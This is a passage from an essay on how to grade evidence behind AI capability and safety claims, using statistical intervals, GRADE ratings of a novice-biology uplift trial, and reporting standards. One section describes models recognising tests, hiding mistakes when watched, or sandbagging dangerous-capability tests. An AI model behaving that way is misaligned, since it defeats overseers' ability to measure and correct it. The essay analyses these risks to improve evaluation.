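The usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, 3 or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, 3 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. A true rate of 45% would easily fit both results.

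Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The difference between 6 and 3 completions adds little to that evidence, and it is just as weak a basis for comparing companies. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* say it is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. These runs cannot establish whether the sceptics are right.

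A tester who cannot do more runs can record more from each one, such as how many steps the model completed rather than only whether it passed or failed. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

All of these intervals describe repeated attempts at one network, so they don't measure how success varies between networks. More attempts at the same range would not help. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access, which is about as much as the runs support.

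### No failures in 300

Safety claims often rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. So no failures in 300 runs gives an upper 95% bound of about 1%. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided kind of interval used for AISI's results would put the upper end at about 3.7/n.)

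At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out 10,000. To get the bound down to one failure a day, a tester would need about three million clean runs. How much a clean test should change someone's existing view of the risk depends on what that view was.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions usually fail to some degree. If a tester wrote 30 prompts and ran each ten times, the 300 runs cover only 30 situations. In the worst case, where each prompt either always fails or never does, the effective n is 30 and the bound is 10%.

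Users also do things that testers did not think of. Suppose a model never fails in the 99% of uses that resemble the test, but fails in a fifth of the other 1%, which are very long conversations that the test left out. At a million uses a day, the model would fail 2,000 times a day, and repeating the test on the original prompts would not reveal these failures.

A low failure rate can still leave a system vulnerable to attackers, because they keep trying. At a failure rate of 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. But if testers chose the most adversarial prompts they could devise, the failure rate in the test will probably be higher than in ordinary use.

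### People as a yardstick

A score of 60% might be far above or far below what a specialist would get. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is rather more worrying than a modest improvement over the previous Gemini model. They disclose that their comparison is flawed on one test, where the experts had answered a harder version than the model had.

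Even a well-documented comparison between AI and humans depends on which people are counted. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3 and says that humans can solve every game. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48%. Both can be true, since a game counts as solvable if at least one person solves it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% is therefore far below the 100% credited to humans as a group, but only about 10 points below the estimated average for individual testers.

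ARC Prize measured efficiency against the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Leaving out the people who gave up makes the human results look better, as it does in METR's task times, so the finding that Astra was more efficient is more reliable.

Human completion times for long tasks are often based on few measurements. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks in that suite take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

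### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, matters most for claims about behaviour. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 2% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see the behaviour in only 0.2% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. More runs would measure the 0.2% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 2%.

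Two other errors are possible. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it might attack a target because it thinks the situation is an exercise, in which case the test overstates how often it would attack if it thought the situation was real.

Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, since it may not write down everything that affects its answer. They can also build tests from records of real use, or compare the rate of misbehaviour in tests with the rate in monitored use. A large gap is a warning, but a small one is reassuring only if the monitoring would catch the behaviour. Anthropic has conceded that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. For a claim that a model rarely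 misbehaves, the right entry for this check will therefore usually be "unknown".

### Who ran the test and who paid

A company's financial interest can bias a result even if nobody falsifies a number. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each of which would answer half of all such questions correctly, and gives each the same kind of 100-question test. The scores will typically vary by about 5 points either side of 50% by chance, and the highest of the ten will be about 58% on average. If the company publishes only that score, readers will see an 8-point improvement that does not exist. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies testing several variants to do well on particular benchmarks.

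Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When Epoch ran the benchmark on OpenAI's o3-mini, the model scored 11%, well below OpenAI's figure. A comment on the discussion page *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that extra computing power, tools or majority voting may explain the gap, and adds that the public had no way to get the higher performance out of the model. OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for its own set-up, but it overstated the performance customers could buy.

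An interested party can be right. OpenAI stood to gain when it argued that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was holding its models back, so its July result deserved some suspicion. ARC Prize then ran a similar set-up on Astra and also found a large effect, so the effect is now much better supported than when only OpenAI had reported it.

### Whether the score measures the ability in its name

A result can pass all eight checks and still lack construct validity, which researchers have begun to test with statistics. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. In that review, only 53.4% of the benchmarks had any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

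The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu applied it to the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and scores on that factor rose with release date. The four benchmarks that are supposed to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps did not form a factor of their own.

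Zhu's second test compared two ways of predicting a model's score on a work benchmark, using either several factors calculated from the other benchmarks or a simple average of those benchmarks. The factors did slightly better, explaining 81% of the variation compared with 77% for the average. The average did better under a different family of prediction methods, but those methods fitted the data less well. So a single "intelligence" score probably misses some structure, but not much.

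Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar dominant factor in an older collection of results, where it seemed to be a proxy for model size. He built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of ability and allows for measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on size and performance alone.

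A high score on a benchmark of office work is therefore fair evidence that the model is recent and generally strong, but much weaker evidence that it has a separate skill at office work. Both studies compare tests only with other tests, so neither can show how well any test predicts performance in an actual job.

### What a report should contain

Most of the eight checks need information that only the testers have. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is a list of what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

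- **Threat relevance:** the danger that the test bears on, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, the quality control, and how far graders agreed with each other.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques the testers used.
- **Performance:** averages or maximums, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
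- **Baseline:** who the human participants were, how they did and how the testers got their best work from them, or the reason for using some other comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what would have falsified it, forecasts of near-term performance, the time allowed for analysis before release, and any notable disagreement.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, against this list. They counted some alternative criteria together, which left 23. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, but no report satisfied any of the other seven. No company gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete finding that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, gave results for a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without an example, so readers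 could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.

Other groups have proposed more general formats. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary sheet for any evaluation of a general-purpose model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers public information about a benchmark, a run and a model into one record. Applying it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models revealed systematic gaps in what developers report.

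McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge how an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself, so a developer can satisfy every criterion with a bad test. Missing information also doesn't prove that the testers did anything wrong. The grader should enter "unknown" and then ask in which direction the missing information could have skewed the result. If a developer claims that its model cannot help with a weapon but does not describe its elicitation, the grader has to consider that the elicitation may have been weak and that a better effort might have produced a higher score.

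## Grading a set of studies with the system used in medicine

After checking each test result separately, a grader still has to decide what the results show together. Doctors have the same problem when studies of a drug disagree, and they have been working on rules for it since the 1970s.

### Why medicine stopped ranking studies by design alone

The older rules ranked studies by their design. Systematic reviews, which gather every study of a question by a stated method, usually came first, followed by randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Next came studies that compare people who happened to take a treatment with people who did not, and then reports of single cases. Expert opinion came last, often together with reasoning from how the body works.

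Randomised trials rank so high because people who choose a treatment differ from people who don't. In the 1990s, many non-randomised comparisons suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after the menopause. In 2002, a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found no such protection. The women who chose hormones were probably healthier and better off to begin with.

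But a hierarchy of study designs ranks a sloppy trial of 20 patients above a careful comparison of 20,000. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) adds that older grading systems mixed up the quality of the evidence with the strength of the advice, left judgements unexplained, and were so numerous that they confused people.

An informal group began work on these faults in 2000 and produced GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations have endorsed or use it. One of them is Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that after 20 years the guidance was scattered over many papers and partly out of date, so some of GRADE's developers wrote a shorter version called Core GRADE.

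A GRADE rating expresses how confident people can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Each outcome gets its own rating, so the evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure may be rated high while the evidence that it prevents deaths is rated low.

Raters first specify the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For an AI claim, these could be the users, the model version with its safeguards and tools, whatever the users would work with otherwise, and what they are trying to do. GRADE therefore suits claims about uplift (how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it) and claims that a safeguard reduces misuse. It is a poor fit for a claim like "this model can solve most of these puzzles", because that involves no comparison.

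### The rating, step by step

GRADE has four levels. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* reprints their official definitions, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the wording for each.

| Certainty | What it means | How to word the result |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate. | "reduces" |
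| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different. | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different. | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different. | "very uncertain" |

In Core GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at High and evidence from other comparisons starts at Low. Some reviewers start all evidence at High. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest* does so because its method for assessing non-randomised studies already deducts for differences between the groups. Randomising is often easier in AI research than in medicine. A developer can cheaply send the same prompts to a model with and without a safeguard, so evidence about safeguards can start at High. Randomised studies of what people do with a model cost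 much more.

Raters then look for five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level each and sometimes by two.

The most familiar is risk of bias, meaning flaws in how the researchers ran the studies. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt (2025) has raters sort the studies into low and high risk of bias, then ask how much weight the high-risk studies carry and whether their results differ from those of the low-risk studies. For AI studies, the eight checks on a single test would help raters make this judgement.

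Inconsistency means that studies of the same question give different results and nobody can explain why. Sometimes the results differ because the effect varies between groups of people, but researchers who search long enough will find such a difference by chance. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) gives criteria for deciding whether to believe a difference between groups, including whether the comparison is within a trial or between trials, and whether the researchers predicted the difference and its direction in advance.

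Indirectness is a mismatch between what the researchers studied and what the claim is about. It is most serious when the measured outcome is a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome people care about. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, give the example of kidney patients whose disturbed calcium levels can lead to fractures. A trial that measures only blood chemistry loses two levels as evidence about fractures, while a trial that measures bone density may lose only one, because bone density probably predicts fractures better.

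Whether reviewers lower a rating for imprecision depends on the threshold they set for the smallest difference that matters. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe trials of steroids for pneumonia in which 29 fewer patients per 1,000 died, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If the threshold is 5 fewer deaths per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it and the rating stays the same. If it is 10, the interval crosses the threshold and the rating of the evidence for an important effect drops one level. The rating usually drops two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

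The last reason is publication bias, where published studies differ from unpublished ones. Guyatt treats a set of small, industry-funded studies as a warning sign. Much of the evidence about AI models fits that description, because developers run many of the studies and choose which to release.

Three things can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence. The first is a large effect, typically at least a doubling or halving of the risk, which hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain. The second is a dose-response gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects. The third is a likely bias that would have weakened the observed effect. For example, if the sickest patients got a drug and still did better than the rest, the drug probably works at least as well as it appears to.

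### Certainty and recommendations

GRADE rates the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Under *Core GRADE 7*, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Schünemann and colleagues describe high-quality trials in which adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gave people with advanced lung cancer a few more months of life. A panel might still make only a conditional recommendation for the added chemotherapy, because some patients would rather avoid the side effects.

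Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to. No trials had tested the antibodies against omicron, but laboratory tests showed that they neutralised it much less well. Guyatt and colleagues report that the organization's panel decided the old trials were only very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against using the antibodies.

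This separation would be useful in arguments about AI. A person who thinks the evidence for a danger is weak can consistently favour safeguards against it, if they are cheap and the danger is grave. Another person can agree with the rating but oppose the safeguards, because the two disagree about costs and values. Another study may not settle that disagreement.

### A randomised trial of AI help for novices

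Few AI safety questions have been tested in a sizeable randomised trial, but one that has is whether chatbots help beginners do hazardous kinds of laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The materials were harmless, and the staff taught them only safety rules.

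The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. All participants had four hours of training in chatbot use before being assigned to a group.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the people with AI help (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed them. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

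Headlines could turn this result into two quite different claims:

1. In that laboratory, access to mid-2025 models made little or no difference to a novice's chance of completing the core tasks.
2. Today's models would make little or no difference to a novice trying to produce a dangerous virus.

Rating both claims from the same trial gives the following.

| | Claim 1: mid-2025 models in the trial | Claim 2: today's models and real misuse |
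|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change (only one trial) | No change (only one trial) |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two or three |
| Imprecision | Down two | Down two |
| Publication bias | No change | No change |
| **Certainty** | **Low** | **Very low** |

These are not official GRADE ratings. The GRADE Working Group expects raters to work from a systematic review, or at least to describe clearly how they found and judged the evidence, and it discourages "modified GRADE approaches". A proper review would also search for other laboratory studies of AI help. Hong and colleagues cite a few, including one by Anthropic, but describe them as small, short or both.

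### Why the claim about the trial gets only a Low rating

The trial does well on risk of bias. An independent statistician ran the randomisation, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures, and they were split almost evenly between the groups (13 with AI and 12 without). Participants did know which group they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried, but the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The researchers relaxed the criterion for success on one task after the trial ended, but this is not worrying because they did not yet know who was in which group.

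The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial, and a finding that chatbots help little would suit those companies. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, which makes it hard to tilt the result afterwards. A greater worry is that companies may have run studies that nobody outside has heard of, which no check on this trial can rule out.

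The rating drops because only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. Core GRADE recommends applying the risk ratio to the internet group's rate, which gives 14 fewer completions per 1,000 novices with AI help, with an interval from 50 fewer to 107 more. If the smallest difference that matters is 30 per 1,000, the interval includes both an important decrease and an important increase, so the evidence loses two levels. In GRADE's wording, the models *may* have made little or no difference.

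The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

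The more limited claim that "mid-2025 models did not help novices in this laboratory as much as the trial's designers expected" gets a better rating. The designers were looking for a rise of 216 completions per 1,000, and the upper end of the interval is 107. The claim is therefore not rated down for imprecision and can stay at High. People who cite the trial as reassurance are justified if this is all they mean.

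### Other outcomes in the same trial

Ratings can differ by outcome. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The counts give a risk ratio of 1.25 with an interval of about 0.97 to 1.60, or from 18 fewer to 333 more successes per 1,000. With the same threshold of 30, this range includes an important increase but no important decrease, so the evidence loses one level and ends at Moderate, meaning that the models *probably* helped with this task. A cautious rater might subtract another level because participants chose which tasks to spend their time on.

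Among the people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This figure comes closer to the effect on someone who perseveres. But people who persevere with AI help may differ from people who persevere without it, so leaving out the rest loses some of randomisation's protection against bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a trial of bowel-cancer screening. An invitation to be screened cut the risk of cancer by 18%. The estimated reduction for people who went was 45%, but that estimate had a higher risk of bias.

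Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis designed after the results were in. They estimated that AI help multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right. Its upper limit happens to match that of the main result. They estimated the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

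The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but it is not clearly better evidence. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can unintentionally pick a flattering one, although alternative versions of this analysis gave broadly similar pooled figures. The interval still includes a substantial decrease, so the claim that AI help raises success on a typical task gets a Low rating too. That claim also concerns single tasks, and a gain of 1.4 times that seems "modest" on one task can multiply over several. If a project needed three independent steps and AI help multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of finishing by about 2.7, though the trial's main result showed no such increase.

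The clearest sign of a benefit is partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is fairly good evidence about how far novices get in eight weeks, but partial progress is only a surrogate for finishing the tasks. If the question is whether novices finish, the evidence would be rated a level or two lower, just as bone density evidence is when the question is about fractures.

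The trial does not show that AI help makes reasoning ability matter less, even though the link between nonverbal reasoning and success at cell culture was significant only in the internet group. In that group, people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 1.95. The odds ratio in the AI group was almost the same, at 1.84, and a direct test found no significant difference between the groups (P = 0.90).

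There was also no dose-response gradient, meaning that people who used the chatbots more did not do clearly better at cell culture than people who used them less. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

### Why the claim about today's models falls further

Claim 2 inherits the two lost levels for imprecision, and it differs from the trial in all four parts of the question.

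The study population differs from people who want to cause harm, who could work on the subject for years and recruit helpers. The participants were paid volunteers who could not study it at home. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a chatbot to examine.

The intervention is different too. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended. Later models do much better on most tests, and developers have built specialised tools for biologists. But the trial's models had no safety classifiers, which ordinary users of commercial models today would usually encounter.

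The comparison has also changed since 2025, when the alternative to a chatbot was the internet without AI. The alternative to today's best model is an older or freely downloadable one, so a new model may add less help than all models provide together.

The largest gap is in the trial's outcome, which is a distant surrogate for misuse. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately with harmless substitutes. Someone with a real project would have to obtain everything and make the whole process work from start to finish. This gap alone justifies lowering the rating by two levels, and the change of models arguably justifies a third level. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

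The claim loses five levels, but the scale has fewer than that, so the rating stops at Very low and doesn't show the full drop. If Hong and colleagues had recruited thousands of people and found the same rates, imprecision would no longer be a problem. Claim 1 would then rise to High, but claim 2 would reach Low at best.

A Very low rating for claim 2 does not support the opposite claim, that today's models give novices a great deal of help with real misuse, because the trial is equally indirect evidence for that. Studies of newer models match the claim better in the model they test but worse in what participants do. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, for instance, used a recent model, Mythos 5.1, but the teams only wrote plans.

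### How people have adapted these methods for AI

Most adaptations come from health care, where AI products are already on sale. Radiologists have borrowed a scale that Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury published in 1991 for judging medical imaging. It runs from technical quality, through accurate diagnosis and changes in doctors' decisions, to better outcomes for patients and benefits for society. The scale ranks evidence by the outcome measured rather than by study design, so readers can easily see when a product has been shown to be accurate but has not been shown to be useful. In 2021, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues applied a version of it to 100 AI products for radiology on the European market. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them, and evidence above the level of diagnostic accuracy for only 18.

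England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has evidence standards that sort digital health products into tiers by what they do. A product that diagnoses or treats people needs more evidence than one that only helps a clinic run its appointments. AI developers could copy this fairly easily by requiring stronger evidence for the claim that a model is safe to run a power station than for the claim that it is safe to summarise emails. The tiers only determine how much evidence a product needs, so someone still has to judge the quality of that evidence.

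Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues organised their systematic review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, around Japan's AI guidelines for business. They sorted 247 studies into 11 areas, including accuracy, fairness and privacy. Accuracy appeared in 143 studies, privacy in two and security in none. The review is useful for seeing which areas researchers have neglected.

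Their substitute for a risk-of-bias assessment is less convincing. Because expert judgement would not scale to so many studies, they scored each one from 0 to 5 on criteria such as whether it named the model and reported the sample size. A badly biased study can still score 5. Restricting the analysis to studies that scored 3 or more changed the results by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as a sign that the results are robust, but it could equally mean that the score has little to do with quality.

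Other researchers have kept the expert checklist and adapted its contents. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies in which language models did parts of a reviewer's work, such as screening articles. They used a modified checklist for studies of diagnostic tests and rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk. But in 99.8% of the tasks, the original researchers did not report fixing the test set before tuning their prompts. Without that precaution, people can tune a prompt to fit the same questions they will use to judge it. A checklist from medicine therefore needs new items to catch the typical flaws in AI studies.

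Policy Atlas, a tool developed at the British innovation charity Nesta, uses AI to summarise research for policymakers. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the tool's developers first asked a language model to give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users could not tell where they came from. Now a model reads each document's title and abstract and assigns it to a category such as "systematic review" or "expert opinion", and fixed rules turn the category into a score. For studies of cause and effect, the rules deduct points for small samples.

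The new scores are easier to understand and challenge, but they largely reproduce the old hierarchy. A title and abstract rarely show whether a trial was well run, so a bad trial and a good one of the same size will often get the same score. The developers acknowledge that their hierarchy reflects one view of evidence, and that in social care, for example, a small study of people's experiences may be what a policymaker needs.

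It is unclear whether anyone has applied the full GRADE procedure to a safety claim about a frontier model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports take a similar approach, but METR uses its own dimensions. Such reviews could easily adopt two parts of GRADE, naming the threshold and recording which deduction lowered the rating.

### Do the rankings undervalue knowledge of how things work?

Philosophers have criticised evidence hierarchies for decades. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism links them. Trials supply the first kind, while the old hierarchies put the second at or near the bottom. Critics often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in the 1840s that handwashing reduced deaths in a maternity ward. Many doctors rejected his figures, partly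 because he had no mechanism they found credible.

Defenders of the hierarchies can answer with cases where a plausible mechanism misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A randomised trial then found that patients on some of these drugs were more likely to die. Guyatt and colleagues accept that raters must sometimes reason from mechanisms when there is no direct evidence, but they call this method "less secure".

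GRADE allows more use of evidence about mechanisms than the older hierarchies did. In the omicron case, knowledge of how the antibodies work was enough to overturn a recommendation based on randomised trials. Russo and Williamson's criticism still partly applies, because GRADE has no separate place to record evidence for a mechanism. Raters consider that evidence when they judge indirectness, and a reader who sees only the final level can't tell how much the rating depended on it.

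### Will the result hold anywhere else?

Nancy Cartwright objects that a trial shows that an intervention worked where it was tested, while people want to know whether it will work in their own setting. That depends on supporting conditions that the trial may not have recorded. One of her examples is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children and seemed to work. A similar programme in Bangladesh did much less, and one explanation is that in many families there, fathers did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what.

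GRADE allows raters to lower the rating for indirectness when the people studied differ from the people a claim is about. But Core GRADE advises that differences between populations seldom justify this, because the relative effect of a treatment is usually similar in different kinds of people. That advice is based on long experience with medical treatments, and nobody has comparable experience with AI help. How much a chatbot helps could easily depend on whether the user can spot a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the models did well on expert-written tests but helped novices so little. For AI claims, it seems safer to lower the rating by one level when the users differ, unless there is evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

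### Do the ratings hide personal judgement?

Jacob Stegenga argues that methods for weighing medical evidence leave so much to discretion that competent people can reach different verdicts on the same studies. The rating of claim 1 supports his argument, since it depends on which of two thresholds is used and neither is obviously right. The evidence dropped two levels to Low with a threshold of 30 completions per 1,000. A threshold of 60 would have dropped it only one level, to Moderate, because the interval would then include an important increase but no important decrease.

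Schünemann and colleagues claim only that GRADE makes judgement explicit, not that it removes it. It does make judgement explicit here. Two people who disagree about claim 1 can find out within a minute that they chose different thresholds. They can then argue about how many extra successes would matter, which is better than arguing about whether the study was "good".

In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues measured how well raters agreed when judging the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the same raters scored about 0.3 when they gave a general impression of the evidence and about 0.7 when they used GRADE. That improvement still left plenty of disagreement, even among trained raters. Raters can also agree without being accurate, since people who learned the same rules will tend to make the same mistakes.

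Some published agreement figures measure something other than agreement between people. Matsuoka and colleagues report near-perfect agreement, 0.985, between the categories that a language model assigned and categories derived from the type of measurement in each study. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but not that people would agree, because no second human rater took part.

A formal rating can also make weak work look respectable. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ, complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. The letter is one person's opinion, but an AI company could do something similar by printing "Moderate certainty" beside a claim and leaving out the reasons. Readers should give very little weight to a rating that comes without its list of deductions.

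### What use is a trial of last year's models?

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. That is quick by medical standards, but developers had released newer models by then. Systematic reviews take even longer. Matsuoka and colleagues searched for studies in January 2025 and published their review in 2026, so every study they reviewed is older than the models most people now use.

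Medicine has a milder form of this problem with devices. Glucose monitors for people with diabetes have improved so quickly that guideline writers repeatedly have to choose between excluding studies of obsolete monitors and including them at a lower rating. For AI, excluding studies of old models would often leave no trials at all, so it makes more sense to include them and lower the rating. Guyatt and colleagues similarly argue that using indirect evidence in general, even at Very low certainty, is better than deciding with no evidence.

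Researchers could also design trials that are quicker to repeat. A trial needs more participants when hardly anyone achieves the outcome it measures. With the same statistical test, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds if 6.6% of the internet group succeed, but only about 110 if 55% do, as on the cell-culture task. Repeating one or two tasks of middling difficulty with each new generation of models would be far cheaper than repeating the whole eight-week trial. The results would be less direct evidence about a complete project, but they would concern current models.

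Benchmarks are the other way to bridge the gap, but for now they are a poor one. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored well on biology tests, and those models did little to raise the completion rate. A higher score for a newer model suggests that it would help more, but a single result isn't enough to estimate how much more.

### Could interpretability supply the missing mechanism?

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. If they could do for models what laboratory tests did for the omicron antibodies, a grader would have a reason to apply an old result to a new situation, or to stop relying on it.

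Claims about behaviour probably offer the best prospects. Suppose a model never lies in 1,000 tests but may have recognised that it was being tested. If researchers found the internal signal for "this is a test", suppressed it and still saw no lies, the original results would become more direct evidence about ordinary use. If the model did lie, those results would lose most of their value. Either finding would be more useful than another 1,000 tests of the same kind.

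Such a finding would need to meet a fairly high standard. Researchers would have to change the signal and see the behaviour change as a result, because a signal that merely rises and falls with the behaviour could be a by-product of it. They would also need some assurance that the model can't produce the same behaviour in another way, which is much harder to establish. Freiesleben notes that researchers have mostly explained narrow skills so far, so for most safety claims interpretability can currently support a rating but not justify one on its own.

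A complete account of a model's internal workings would help less with claims about uplift, because it would not explain how a person turns a chatbot's answer into a finished experiment. That person has to understand the advice, notice the mistakes and do the work by hand. In the novice trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

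## Grading an argument made of many parts

GRADE rates the evidence for one outcome at a time, but a company that wants to release a model has to defend many claims, for example about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how quickly staff would notice trouble. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power combine such claims in a safety case. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's (now the AI Security Institute's) definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as nascent.

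### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk". Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they give an argument for every step.

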